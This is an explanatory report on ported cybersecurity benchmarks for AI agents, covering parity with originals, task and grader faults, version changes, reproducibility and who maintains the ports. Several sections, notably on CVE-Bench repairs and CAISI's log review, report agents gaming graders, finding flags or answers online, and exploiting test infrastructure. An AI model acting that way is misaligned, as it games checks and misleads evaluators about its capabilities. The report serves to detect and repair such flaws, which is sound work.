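| CyberGym in Harbor | 64.0% in the original, 66.0% in the port, on ten tasks | Model, agent and settings |
| CyberGym in Inspect | 9.4% in the paper, 11.6% in the port, on 1,507 tasks | Model and difficulty level; similar step limit |
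| 3CB in Inspect | 73% in the paper, 81.8% in the port | Model |
| InterCode-CTF in Inspect | An old score for Gemini Ultra 1.0 and new scores for later models | Most of the tasks |
| Cybench in Inspect | None | |

UK AISI's CyberGym run is more useful than Harbor's for finding widespread faults, because it covered the whole suite at the standard difficulty level. It is less useful for measuring the effect of the port, because it compared a new agent with the best result from the paper's agents. Its results also apply only to the version of the port repaired in April 2026. The comparison for *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* is even less useful for measuring the port's effect, because so much else changed too.

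The port of Zhang and colleagues' suite has not been compared with the original. This is the most serious gap, because the version that government institutes use reportedly derives from that port. The solution scripts can't replace this comparison, because they run without a model.

Maintainers could do a quick check by comparing the port's scores with the unguided scores on the Cybench leaderboard. The port lacks one of the original tasks, which could raise or lower a 50% score by about 1.3 points, depending on whether the agent had solved that task. A parity experiment would need to run the same agent on the 39 shared tasks in both versions, which means adapting either Stanford's agent to Inspect or an Inspect agent to Stanford's code.

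## What flaws do ports inherit or introduce, and how are they found?

A port inherits any fault in the files it takes from the original benchmark, and the porter's own code can add more. Some faults lower scores by making a task impossible, while others raise them by giving credit to an agent that never used the skill the task was meant to test. Evaluators look for both kinds by running reference solutions, reviewing the benchmark's code against a checklist, and reading logs. Language models now do much of the log reading.

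### Where the faults come from

If a task seems broken in a port, the simplest test is to run its reference solution in both the port and the original code. If the solution fails in both, the fault was probably inherited, but if it fails only in the port, porting probably introduced the fault. This test won't catch a scorer that accepts wrong answers, because a correct solution would still pass.

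Cyber suites often inherit faults from old servers and set-up files. Zhuo and colleagues listed seven InterCode-CTF tasks affected by contest servers that had shut down. They also had trouble with NYU CTF Bench, a suite of 200 challenges from the CSAW hacking contest, because some tasks lacked the Docker files that start their servers. *CTFusion* (2026) describes a more thorough attempt to rebuild that suite, in which 26 of 210 challenges looked faulty. Five of the 26 were probably designed that way, with features such as fake flags or hidden files. The rebuild fixed 11 of the other 21, but five others had lost essential files and could not be repaired.

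Porters can easily add faults too. Zhang and colleagues warn that anyone who builds a task environment may make the task unsolvable or open an unintended way to the flag. When OpenAI tested its o1-preview model, one task had both faults. The challenge was broken, but the model completed it through a weakness in the test infrastructure. Faults in Inspect ports include the wrong attack file in the CyberGym port, the misapplied turn limit in the 3CB port and bugs in the port of DeepMind's in-house tasks.

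### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, July 2025) lists 43 checks for agent benchmarks. Ten concern task validity, meaning that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill the task should test. Another 20 concern outcome validity, meaning that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent solved the task. The remaining 13 cover how developers report results.

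The group applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, only one of which, Cybench, was a cyber suite. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. The faults could misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. On the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing scored 38% and beat an agent based on GPT-4o. Those tasks include impossible requests, for which the scorer only checked that the agent had left the database unchanged. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on the browser section by 28 percentage points.

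### What the repairs did to CVE-Bench

The group used CVE-Bench as its worked example of how to repair a benchmark. Yuxuan Zhu led the work on both CVE-Bench and the checklist, so the group was correcting its own code.

The larger repair changed the grading of attacks in which the agent infers a database's contents by making it pause and timing the reply. The grader had checked the database log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by putting the command in a part of a query that never ran. Version 2.0 requires the agent to extract actual data, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

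The other repair concerned attacks that trick a website into contacting a forbidden server. The grading program only checked whether anyone had contacted that server, so agents could pass by contacting it directly. The developers became suspicious when an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model by then, kept succeeding at a complex task. After they restricted the server to traffic from the website, success rates fell by up to 10%.

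Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that the database repair changed nine tasks and the server repair changed three. Those are 22.5% and 7.5% of the 40-task suite, so neither repair could have lowered a full-suite score by the amount stated. The stated percentages probably describe success rates on the affected tasks alone. If so, the two faults together added at most about 8 points to a full-suite score, which is still large compared with the best agent's original score of 13%.

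Version 2.0 also fixed two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success, and one that let anyone open the administrator's page without a password. It corrected a timing problem in which the grading program and the website could start in the wrong order and give different results between runs. Anyone who ported the first version and kept its grading program would have inherited all these faults.

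The grading program may also miss real successes. Bulanek (2026), in *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*, reports that it can crash while checking an attack, and the benchmark's code then records a failure. Bulanek triggered the crash without a model. On one task, the published solution passed, but a leftover process on the target machine made the grading program crash. Successful attacks are more likely to leave a machine in a messy state, so these crashes would mostly lower the scores of the strongest agents. The size of the effect is unknown because Bulanek gives no corrected scores. Bulanek also runs a company that sells automated security tests, but anyone with the benchmark can repeat the demonstration. A simple fix is to stop the run when the grading program crashes instead of recording a failure.

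Cybench passed every check on tasks and scoring that applied to it. The reviewers recorded that agents couldn't directly reach the container with the answer. CAISI later found that agents running its version of Cybench had discovered a flag in a configuration file. CAISI doesn't say whether the file came from Stanford's code or from a port, so either the reviewers missed a fault in the original or somebody added one afterwards. Andy Zhang and Percy Liang of Stanford worked on both Cybench and the checklist, which is another reason for an outside review. Even if the original passes, that doesn't show that a port is sound when nobody has checked the port's files.

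### CAISI's search of its own logs

In November 2025, CAISI published the results of a search for cheating in its past evaluations, written up by Hamin and Edelman. They defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works, in a way that invalidates the measurement. They distinguished solution contamination, where the agent finds information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the scorer without doing the task.

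A model can meet the definition without breaking a stated rule. CAISI admitted it had never told models not to look up Cybench flags or walkthroughs, so some of what it found was partly due to its own prompts.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a review tool that CAISI built on Inspect because there were too many logs for people to read. Three models read each log alongside a list of the benchmark's known risks and examples of what to flag or ignore. They also received the original score and the intended solution, which for Cybench meant write-ups and reference exploits. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases where the average was at least 5. Staff then checked each case of successful cheating by hand.

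Agents succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the rates were 0.1% for solution contamination and 0.2% for grader gaming. All four rates are lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed some cases.

The Cybench cases all involved finding answers online. Only o3 and GPT-5 succeeded this way, GPT-5 more often. The 0.3% figure includes many logs from weaker models that never did, so it probably understates the problem for newer models. In one part of the review, every model tried to guess a flag on at least one task, but none of the guesses worked.

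On CVE-Bench, agents sometimes achieved the required effect without using the intended vulnerability, for example by overloading the target server. These false successes made up 4.8% of all attempts, including failed ones. If agents succeeded in half of their attempts, almost one success in ten would have been false. Several models found the same loopholes in particular tasks, and even GPT-4o found one, so repairing a few tasks could prevent many of the false successes.

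CAISI responded by rewriting its prompts. The CVE-Bench prompt now states that an attempt will fail unless the agent uses the described vulnerability. It also allows agents to inspect the target's source code, which CAISI considered reasonable but the old wording seemed to forbid. The reviewing models also raised fewer false alarms once the prompts made clear what was allowed.

### What the network settings put within reach

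Sandbox settings can change how much an agent cheats on the same port of a contest-based suite, because they determine which websites the agent can visit. Cybench, by Zhang and colleagues, uses challenges from past contests, and players published write-ups of many of them afterward. In the Inspect port, an agent can reach those write-ups from the default Docker sandbox, but a user who chooses Kubernetes can block the sites.

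Cutting off the internet completely also blocks legitimate uses. The agents in CAISI's logs used it mostly to install software, and sometimes to read documentation or look up the factors of large numbers for cryptography tasks. CAISI therefore decided to run coding evaluations offline but let agents in cyber evaluations install packages and visit approved sites. This seems a sensible compromise for contest challenges. It may be riskier for suites based on real vulnerabilities, because an agent could install a newer version of the software and see how its developers fixed the flaw. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 used a package manager to find a fix this way.

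Evaluators still have to check the logs and task files for solutions that the model memorised in training and flags left in the sandbox, because no network setting can remove either.

### How well models find faults in logs

The largest test of automated log review on Inspect benchmarks is reported in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, July 2026). The test used only benchmarks that had an Inspect version, which reduced differences in scaffolds and log formats. It included one cyber suite, CVE-Bench, with 80 logs from Claude Opus 4.6, but not Cybench.

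They wrote scanners, which are prompts that tell a model to look for a particular fault, and ran them with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scanners covered four faults:

- access to the answer
- tools that fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability
- unclear instructions about the form of the answer
- tasks that an agent can pass by guessing

The table compares the scanners with human graders on logs the researchers kept out of development. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of flags that were correct, and a perfect scanner would score 1.

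| Fault | Real cases found by GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 flags that were right | F1, GPT-5.4 | F1, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 70% | 39% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tool failure | 74% | 16% | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 37% | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Guessing | 93% | 62% | 0.74 | 0.54 |

The weak result for tool failure matters most here because broken tools are a typical porting fault. GPT-5.4 found most of the real cases, but about five of every six flags were false alarms. Commands often fail in normal agent work, and the scanner often failed to distinguish difficulty that the benchmark's designers intended from difficulty they didn't. The 74% estimate is rough because the graders confirmed only ten real cases. They could also see the scanners' verdicts while grading, which may have inflated the agreement.

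The scanners still found faults that would have been hard to spot by reading a few logs at random. In CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, the code for drawing a graph sometimes contained the answer. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent found the official fix in the project's history and copied it.

The findings for CVE-Bench were less clear. Some goals were vague, such as one to change the database "as much as possible", and the required format for a stolen file was confusing. One agent seemed to remember a secret key from training and used it to pass. The human grader rated this only as a potential problem, because the key belonged to real software and was publicly known, so an attacker might know it too. The scanner that checks whether agents accessed the answer flagged almost every CVE-Bench log, because the tasks are designed to have agents obtain forbidden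 information.

CAISI had a similar problem with CTF challenges, and its reviewers became much more reliable once they had the intended solutions. It published no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how much better its tool is than the general scanners. It is still plausible that having the solutions improved reliability, which gives porters another reason to keep the solution scripts. CAISI suggests sharing solutions only on request, or protecting them from automated copying, to keep them out of training data.

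A clean set of logs is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose a fault appears in a share p of logs and a reader notices it with probability s. If the logs are independent, the chance of finding nothing in n logs is:

(1 − ps)ⁿ

Mohl and colleagues wanted to rule out a fault rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. They estimated that this would take about 75 logs with no faults found if human readers catch 80% of faults, or 120 if a scanner detects half. One run of the Cybench port produces 39 logs. By the same formula, finding no faults in them would rule out only rates above about 9% for the human readers and 15% for the scanner.

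### Checking the files as well as the logs

Models can also look for faults in the task files. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested this on two non-cybersecurity scientific benchmarks. In ScienceAgentBench, the method found 12 faults that the benchmark's developers confirmed, including some that made tasks unsolvable. On a set of 50 bioinformatics tasks, it matched 83.3% of the problems that experts had identified, for less than $15. A ported cybersecurity benchmark might cost more to check because its tasks often include several machines, but even a few times that price would be small compared with the cost of a full run.

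Some faults only appear when the task runs. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which covers the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, requires at minimum that a known correct solution and the scorer both run reliably within the benchmark's limits. Some of the tasks it revised had run into memory or disk limits. This standard is worth copying for cyber ports, because a solution script may pass on a developer's powerful machine but fail on a smaller one. The auditors also gathered reports from users, because in early trials auditing alone did not reliably catch tasks that had changed over time.

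### Broken tasks among the hardest ones

Tasks that every agent fails are a good place to look for faults. Shi and colleagues did this when they chose tasks for Harbor-Index, a short set of hard tasks from benchmarks in Harbor. They started with 6,627 tasks and kept the 1,311 that three leading models solved in no more than a third of their attempts. They then used a model to narrow these to 307, which 14 people reviewed. About a third of the hardest candidates were broken.

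Broken tasks are concentrated among those that agents fail, so this finding doesn't mean that a third of all benchmark tasks are broken. If 5% of the original 6,627 tasks were broken and all the broken ones were among the 1,311, they would make up a quarter of that group. As agents solve more of a suite, broken tasks account for a larger share of the remaining failures, and the last few points may be impossible to earn.

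Many of the faults came from the original benchmarks. One programming task in SWE-bench Pro required particular labels and log messages that its instructions never mentioned, so a correct program could fail. The fault in GAIA2, a benchmark of agents in simulated everyday situations, came from the Harbor port. The scorer waited for simulated events that the port never triggered, so every attempt at the four tasks under review ran out of time. Harbor's three stages of code review had not prevented this. The tasks had reached the final reviewers because they looked extremely hard.

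Neither example is from cybersecurity, but a cyber port could have the same problem if an attack depends on another part of the simulation, such as a user who opens a message. An agent would then fail no matter how good its attack was.

### One repair for everyone, or one error for everyone

The best argument for a shared version is the time people waste repairing their own copies. This has happened with NYU CTF Bench, which is not among the cyber suites in Inspect Evals. In 2025, Zhuo and colleagues listed seven of its tasks as affected by missing Docker configurations. In May 2026, *CTFusion* reported repairs to three of those tasks, and *CyberEvolver*, following the clean-up by Zhuo and colleagues, left out eight tasks that wouldn't start reliably. With a shared version, other groups could have used one group's repairs.

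CAISI's internal copy of CVE-Bench had the same problem. The benchmark's developers had released version 2.0 by the time CAISI published its review, but CAISI was still working to add the changes to its copy.

A shared version also spreads errors. Abbas and colleagues, who maintained Inspect Evals, warned that central collections could become "single points of failure" that pass mistakes on to everyone who uses them. They also worried that researchers might all rely on the same tests and overlook important abilities. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what security agents cost to run, took its 39 hacking tasks from the Cybench port in Inspect Evals, so any broken task would have affected its results.

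Users of the same port can't find such an error by comparing results. In the joint testing exercise, a task broken in the shared version of Cybench would have failed at all three sites and looked like a consistent result. If each site had used its own version, differing results might have led someone to the fault.

A shared version still seems better than separate copies, which have faults too and fewer people looking for them. But this advantage depends on users reading logs and reporting what they find. Users will probably notice an obvious fault quickly, such as a task that never starts. A fault that raises every model's score by a few points could go unnoticed for years, because the scores would still look believable.

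Occasionally comparing a port with an independent one would help catch less obvious faults. CyberGym already has separate ports in Inspect and Harbor. Running the same agent on a few dozen tasks in both would show where their results differ, although it would miss any fault both inherited from the original.

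## Can last year's score still be reproduced?

Every repair to a port slightly changes the test, so even a well-maintained benchmark's new scores can be hard to compare with its old ones. An evaluator can try to reproduce an old score by rerunning the same model on the same version of the port, but this is often difficult because software and models change. The evaluator could instead recalculate the score from records of the original run, but usually can't because nobody published them.

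### What changed under the same names

The Inspect ports of Cybench, InterCode-CTF and DeepMind's in-house suite each have a public changelog. All three kept their names through the following changes in 2026.

| Date | Port | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | DeepMind in-house | 2.1.0 | The scorer records a failure when it can't read the flag, instead of raising an error |
| 9 February | InterCode-CTF | 2.1.0 | The task files come from one fixed commit of the original repository |
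| 16 February | All three | 2-A or 3-A | New numbering only |
| 4 March | Cybench | 3-A | The MOTP task removed over its GPL licence, leaving 39 tasks |
| 21 April | InterCode-CTF and DeepMind in-house | 4-A | The default agent replaced |
| 1 May | DeepMind in-house | 5-A | A message limit no longer acts as a limit on submissions |
| 5 May | DeepMind in-house | 6-A | The wrongly worded password task corrected |
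| 11 June | Cybench | 3-B | Users can choose any sandbox system |

The new agent is probably the biggest obstacle to comparing scores. When a company's content filter blocked the model's reply, which is especially likely in hacking tasks, the old agent could keep retrying until it reached its message limit. UK AISI says the new agent fixes this, but the new agent also changes the prompt. If a model stops without using a tool, the message urging it to continue now includes a reminder to call the submit tool.

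The maintainers warned that this reminder may lead models to submit earlier. That would help an agent that has found the flag but not yet submitted it, and hurt one that submits a guess too soon. The maintainers published no scores for the same model with both agents, so it is not known whether the reminder raises or lowers scores.

The fault corrected on 1 May concerned the new agent, so it was probably introduced with that agent ten days earlier. The port had applied its 50-message limit to wrong submissions instead of messages, the same mistake as in the 3CB port. During those ten days, an agent could have had up to 50 tries at each flag, with no message limit from the port. Scores from that period may be too high, especially on tasks where the flag is a password that an agent could guess.

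DeepMind's in-house suite went through three new versions in 15 days, so even knowing the month of a run isn't enough to tell which version was used. The scoring change in February also matters because it lets a long run continue after a sandbox fault but now counts the fault against the model.

A changelog can also start too late. The one for the port of Zhang and colleagues' suite begins in February 2026, after the move to Inspect Cyber had already changed the port. The June 2025 documentation listed a limit of three wrong submissions and the 30-message limit. The November version listed neither, and it renamed the option that selects tasks. Someone trying to repeat a mid-2025 score using only the changelog would learn about the missing task but not about the missing limits.

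### How the version numbers work

Since February 2026, every task in Inspect Evals has had a version made of a number and a letter, such as 3-A. Under the rules in the project's *Task Versioning* document, maintainers raise the number when a change could make new results not comparable with old ones, for example a different prompt, dataset or scoring rule. They raise the letter when a change affects how people run the task, such as a renamed option. The number and letter move independently and never go back, so the version after 1-C could be 2-C but not 2-A.

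Cybench's changes fit this scheme well. Removing MOTP raised the number from 2 to 3, and the new choice of sandboxes in June changed only the letter. But InterCode-CTF went from 2.1.0 to 3-A when it adopted the scheme, with no listed change to the test. A new number is therefore a reason to read the changelog, but it doesn't prove that scores have changed.

The Inspect Evals package, which contains all the ports, has a separate three-part version number, such as 0.30.0. Under its *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, a fix to a scorer or dataset raises only the last part, even if it changes scores considerably. The package number identifies the code, but the size of the jump between two package numbers is a poor guide to whether results are comparable.

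Inspect's logs record the task version along with the versions of Inspect and Inspect Evals. Published scores should come with the same details. The maintainers' report for the *InterCode* port gives the task version, 2.1.0, which shows that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were tested with the old agent. If someone gets a different result with the current version, the change of agent is one likely explanation.

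### The effect of one missing task

Suppose a model solved 30 of Cybench's original 40 tasks, a score of 75.0%. Removing MOTP changes the score to:

(30 − s) / 39

Here s is 1 if the model had solved MOTP, which makes the new score 29 of 39 (74.4%), and 0 if it hadn't, which makes the new score 30 of 39 (76.9%). If the model attempted each task several times, s is the share of its MOTP attempts that succeeded, and the new score is between those two.

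The change is small compared with the standard error, which is about 7 points for a score of 75% on 40 tasks. But it can separate models that used to be tied. If two models each solved 30 tasks and only one solved MOTP, their scores are now 2.6 points apart, although their results on the individual tasks haven't changed.

Anyone who kept the result for each task can make this correction exactly, without running the model again, but the 75% alone isn't enough to tell which of the two new scores is right. The effect of the new agent in the DeepMind-derived ports can't be calculated this way, because nobody knows how the old model would have performed with it.

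For changes like that, Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* recommends either rerunning the older models on the new version or running new models on the old version. Rerunning older models tests every model on the repaired version, but it costs money and is impossible for retired models such as Gemini 1.0. Running new models on the old version avoids those reruns but keeps the old faults. For example, version 5-A of DeepMind's in-house suite still asks for a password hash when the flag is the password.

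Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to run an old version. The user finds the change that introduced the next version and installs the package from the commit just before it. Its example is MLE-bench, a set of competitions in machine learning rather than cybersecurity. GPT-4o beat the median human entry in 59.1% of competitions on version 4-B and 45.5% on version 3-A, which allowed less time per competition.

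The guide attributes the drop to the shorter time limit. That is a sensible guess, but each score has a standard error of more than 10 points, so chance could also explain the difference. The example is more useful as instructions than as evidence of how much a time limit matters.

### Changes in the framework

A task's version number covers the port's own code, while the framework underneath changes much faster. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists 11 releases of Inspect between 6 and 31 October 2026. Several of them could change the score on a task that nobody had touched:

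- Version 0.3.277 stopped two text-matching scorers from giving full marks when the correct answer was empty after clean-up.
- Version 0.3.278 changed the order of text and images in some prompts, with a warning that "baselines may shift on rerun".
- Versions 0.3.281 and 0.3.283 changed how Inspect counts working time, so the same time limit may allow more or less work.
- Version 0.3.282 fixed a fault that made Gemini 2.5 Pro repeat tool calls after it had already received a result.

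The Gemini fix is the most relevant to hacking tasks, because an agent that repeats its commands uses up its turns. If Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on a CTF suite in November than in September, the increase might come from the fix and not from better hacking.

A framework update can also break a port. Since version 0.3.286, Inspect has read files in Docker containers with the rights of the container's default user instead of with privileged access. This is a reasonable security measure, but a scorer that relied on the old access to read a hidden flag would stop working. If the port records an unreadable flag as a failure, as DeepMind's in-house suite now does, the broken scorer would make the agent look weak. This problem is possible, though it has not been reported, and running the solution scripts after each update would catch it.

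Two installs of the same version of Inspect Evals can use different versions of Inspect. According to the UK AI Security Institute's package listing, Inspect Evals 0.30.0 accepts Inspect 0.3.285 or later. Inspect Cyber 0.1.0 accepts any version from 0.3.86 up to, but not including, 0.4.0. Two people who install the same port a month apart may run it on different versions of Inspect, even though their logs will show the same task version.

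To judge whether two results are comparable, users should compare the Inspect versions in the logs as well as the task versions. If the Inspect versions differ, users should also check the changes in between. The Inspect Evals guidance, which requires only matching task versions, is too generous.

### What pinning fixes

Pinning means tying part of a test to one exact version. Inspect Evals' maintainers already pin many datasets, and the project's *Best Practices for Evaluations* advises contributors to load data from a specific commit instead of a branch that can change. The guide has no such advice for container images, even though they contain most of a cyber task.

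People usually refer to an image by a name and a tag, such as "latest". The image's owner can move the tag to a new image at any time, whereas a digest always refers to the same image. The set-up file for one of DeepMind's in-house tasks specifies `marshw/idor` without a tag or digest, so Docker fetches whatever image currently has the default tag. The owner could replace that image without any change to the port's code or version number.

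The InterCode-CTF port builds the agent's container from a recipe, and the default settings list 20 system packages and 14 Python packages without version numbers. So someone who builds the container today may get newer tools than someone who built it in February.

Each kind of pin leaves something free to change:

| What the evaluator pins | What stays the same | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
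| The port's commit | Task list, prompts, scorer and default limits | Python packages, images fetched by tag, the model |
| Exact Python packages | Inspect and the other libraries | Software inside the containers, the model |
| Image digests | Every file in each image | Software the agent downloads during a run, outside websites, the model |
| A dated model name | The model version that the company offers under that name | Whether the company still offers it |

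Pinning the commit alone is not enough, because the instructions for running an old version use `pip`, which installs the old port but may combine it with recent libraries. To reproduce an old score, it is safer to install from a copy of the repository with `uv`, which can use the repository's lockfile, a list of exact package versions.

A digest also can't keep an image available if the registry deletes it, so evaluators who may need to repeat a run should save their own copies. It can't preserve anything outside the image either. No pin in the port could have prevented the website change that caused the mismatch in InterCode-CTF's task 59.

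Pinning preserves faults as well as working code. For important results, it makes sense to keep a pinned copy for repeating old runs and a maintained copy for testing new models. Running the same model on both would show how much their scores differ.

### The census of past claims

An evaluator with good records doesn't need to rerun anything. In August 2026, Qin and Tong of Wuhan University checked how often such records were available. For *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026), they examined Inspect Evals at a single commit and tried to reconstruct past claims from public evidence. Their method depends on three terms:

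- The *frozen evidence* is the saved record of a run, such as the models' answers, the grades and a list of any unfinished attempts.
- The *admitted readings* are the ways of turning that evidence into a result that reviewers accept as answering the same question.
- The *claim* is the exact statement under test, such as a score, the name of the best model or a full ranking.

Qin and Tong calculated the result under each admitted reading. If every reading gave the same answer, the claim held. They listed disputed readings separately and used them only to see how sensitive the answer was.

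The rules for combining repeated attempts show why the readings matter. Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different scores if one success in ten attempts counts as a pass, so whether they are equally good depends on the reading.

Qin and Tong found that a change in scoring reversed the order of two models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures how often attackers can hijack an AI agent with hidden instructions. By the published method, attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.0 Flash 20.8% of the time and against GPT-4o mini 27.2% of the time. Counting only runs in which the agent also completed its user's task, the figures were 32.0% and 19.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the safest of the three under both methods. The second method is one of the disputed readings of the benchmark, and the ranking held under the admitted readings.

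### Why 110 of 124 stopped

The repository held 129 candidate benchmarks, which Qin and Tong call units. They left out one they had already audited and four that relied on files that could change. Of the remaining 124, 14 had enough evidence to test a past claim.

Qin and Tong sorted the reasons for 103 of the 110 by the first thing missing. The other seven came from a random sample of ten, which they recorded separately.

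| First thing missing | Units |
|---|---|
| Sources or results that could be tied together reliably | 47 |
| Saved outputs from the systems under comparison | 35 |
| The decisions of a model that graded the answers | 9 |
| A shared measure, or measures of the same thing | 8 |
| A rule for missing or unfinished results | 2 |
| A single clear claim | 1 |
| The final state of the test machines | 1 |

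A unit that stopped at one missing item may also have lacked later ones, so the table understates how often those later items were missing. For example, saved outputs may well have been missing from more than 35 units.

The evidence needed for regrading also depends on the kind of task. To regrade a flag task, an evaluator needs little more than the submitted text and the correct flag. Regrading stopped for two general agent benchmarks in the random sample, AgentBench and CORE-Bench, because nobody had saved the files or machine states that their scorers inspect. A suite such as CVE-Bench, where the grader checks what an attack did to a live website, would probably need similar records.

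Even with complete evidence, whether a port scored higher or lower than its original could depend on how the results were averaged. One unit in the random sample was BBEH, a reasoning benchmark with 23 tasks, unrelated to hacking. Qin and Tong compared GPT-4o's results in the Inspect port with those in the original paper. GPT-4o answered 21.5% of all questions correctly in the port, against 22.3% in the paper. But its adjusted harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the tasks where the model did worst, was higher in the port, at 7.9% against 6.0%.

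### The InterCode-CTF record

The random sample also included the InterCode-CTF port, but the check of it stopped. The check was meant to test which of the systems the maintainers tried had solved the most of the 78 tasks. The public evidence was total scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 and a note that Gemini 3 Pro's run was unfinished after 42 tasks. It included no results for individual tasks from any of the three.

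Qin and Tong chose not to guess the results of Gemini's 36 unfinished tasks. Counting them as failures would limit its score to 54% even if it had solved every task it completed. Leaving them out would compare results on 42 tasks with results on 78, and the tasks that ran for more than 40 minutes were probably harder than the rest.

Gemini's results on the 42 tasks it finished might have been enough to show which model scored higher. Opus solved 73 of the 78 tasks and failed five, so if Gemini had failed six or more of the tasks it finished, Opus would have been ahead regardless of the other 36. With fewer failures, the ranking would have remained uncertain.

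The totals show that Opus solved three more tasks than GPT-5.1 in those runs. They are weak evidence that Opus is better at such tasks, and complete records wouldn't have helped much. Even if GPT-5.1 had failed all five tasks that Opus failed, the two models would have had different results on only three tasks. If either model were equally likely to be the one that solved each of those three, the same model would solve all three a quarter of the time.

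Records for each task would have been more useful than totals for comparing versions of the suite. They would show exactly how Opus did on the tasks that the port shares with DeepMind's version, whereas the totals give only a range. Anyone could also use them to recalculate the scores without task 59 or any other task later found to be broken.

Qin and Tong would have accepted a table of results by task, with unfinished tasks marked. For this port, the table would have 78 rows per model. Inspect's logs already contain these results, so the maintainers would only have had to save and publish them. A table of passes and failures also avoids the risk that full logs could reveal flags and working solutions to future models.

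### How far the result reaches

The census tested whether outsiders could reconstruct past claims from public evidence. It did not test whether the benchmarks work, so a unit whose reconstruction stopped may still run correctly and give sound scores. A new run can't change the verdict on an old claim, because it produces evidence about a different event.

Qin and Tong searched the repository, the papers and documentation it links to, and the files those sources point to. Records in private storage would not have counted, and evaluators such as UK AISI may be able to reconstruct many of their own results. The count also depends on people's decisions about which claim to test and what evidence it needs. A narrower claim about InterCode-CTF, such as which of the two finished runs had the higher total, would have needed less evidence.

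The paper says little about cyber suites, and its appendices describe only two of the ports discussed here. InterCode-CTF stopped, and DeepMind's in-house suite was never counted because its images had no digests. The paper gives no separate total for cybersecurity, so we can't conclude that about one cyber port in nine has adequate records.

The rule that excluded DeepMind's suite covered only external files that a port downloads. InterCode-CTF passed it despite the 34 packages without version numbers, so passing doesn't mean that someone could rebuild the same test environment.

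In 2025, Abbas and colleagues proposed a shared database of trusted evaluation results, with a record of where each one came from, so that organisations would not have to pay for the same runs again. If the database kept results for each task, it would also supply much of the evidence that Qin and Tong found missing. The Inspect Evals Register now lets contributors list the commit and version behind each reported score, which makes tests easier to rerun. However, its standard results table contains summary figures, not the outcome of each task.

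## Who maintains the ported benchmarks, and who pays?

Generality Labs, a nonprofit in London, maintains the ports in Inspect Evals as of late 2026. Arcadia Impact maintained them before that, mostly with money from the UK AI Security Institute. The university groups that wrote the original benchmarks rarely maintain the ports themselves. Most of what outsiders know about the cost comes from Arcadia's own figures, which it published in a September 2025 appeal for funding.

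### From Arcadia Impact to Generality Labs

Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a handful of examples for Inspect users, according to its *About the Register*. AISI, Arcadia and the Vector Institute formally launched it that November. At the launch, AISI reported that more than 50 people had contributed to Inspect itself, including staff from other safety institutes and from AI companies.

Arcadia worked through its AI Safety Engineering Taskforce, a group of remote engineers. From January 2025 the Institute paid the taskforce to manage Inspect Evals, and by September it had delivered work worth about £110,000, though Arcadia couldn't give an exact figure because the first contract also covered other work. Arcadia sometimes paid extra contractors from its own budget, including analysts who built a model for estimating costs. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that Open Philanthropy,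 a large American grant-maker, supported the coordination of the five-week volunteer cohorts. So volunteers wrote many of the ports unpaid, and the grants and contracts paid for people to organise them, review their code and fix it later.

Generality Labs took over the repository from Arcadia at some point in the year after Arcadia's appeal, but the handover can't be dated more exactly. In an undated comment, Jay wrote that Arcadia still ran the repository but was restructuring, and that the outcome was uncertain. By the time the maintainers explained their May 2026 decision to keep new evaluations in outside repositories, Generality Labs was maintaining the template for writing them. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), released on 25 September, lists Generality Labs as maintainer of the whole repository. Generality Labs may have come out of Arcadia's restructuring, but the project's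 documents don't confirm this, and they don't include a reason for the change or the source of Generality Labs' funding.

The Institute still has a formal role. The code remains in a British government GitHub account, and the package listing still names the Institute as author. The Institute could presumably appoint another maintainer without moving the code, whether or not it still pays for the work.

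### The shortfall of autumn 2025

In its proposal for September to November 2025, Arcadia Impact asked the Institute to raise its capacity from 1.5 full-time staff to 3.0. Instead, capacity fell to 1.2, with expected funding of £53,000. Arcadia attributed the cut to the Institute's budget limits and to a new requirement that the contract price include 20% VAT.

Arcadia had promised contributors a first response to code changes within three days and follow-up replies within 24 hours. It also aimed to respond to bug reports within three days, usually with a fix. From past data, it estimated that meeting these targets more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineering work, but it expected to have fewer than 45. These are presumably weekly figures, since 45 hours is 1.2 times a 37.5-hour week. If so, this work alone required about 1.8 full-time staff. The estimate left out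 growth in demand and urgent requests from prominent users, some of whom needed help within about a day.

Users and contributors had told Arcadia that slow responses were a significant problem. Two contributors quoted in the appeal reported faster reviews. One usually got a review within 24 hours, and the other, Anthony Duong, got five of six within three business days. Arcadia had asked for supporting statements, so these two may not be typical, and they described the service before the expected cut.

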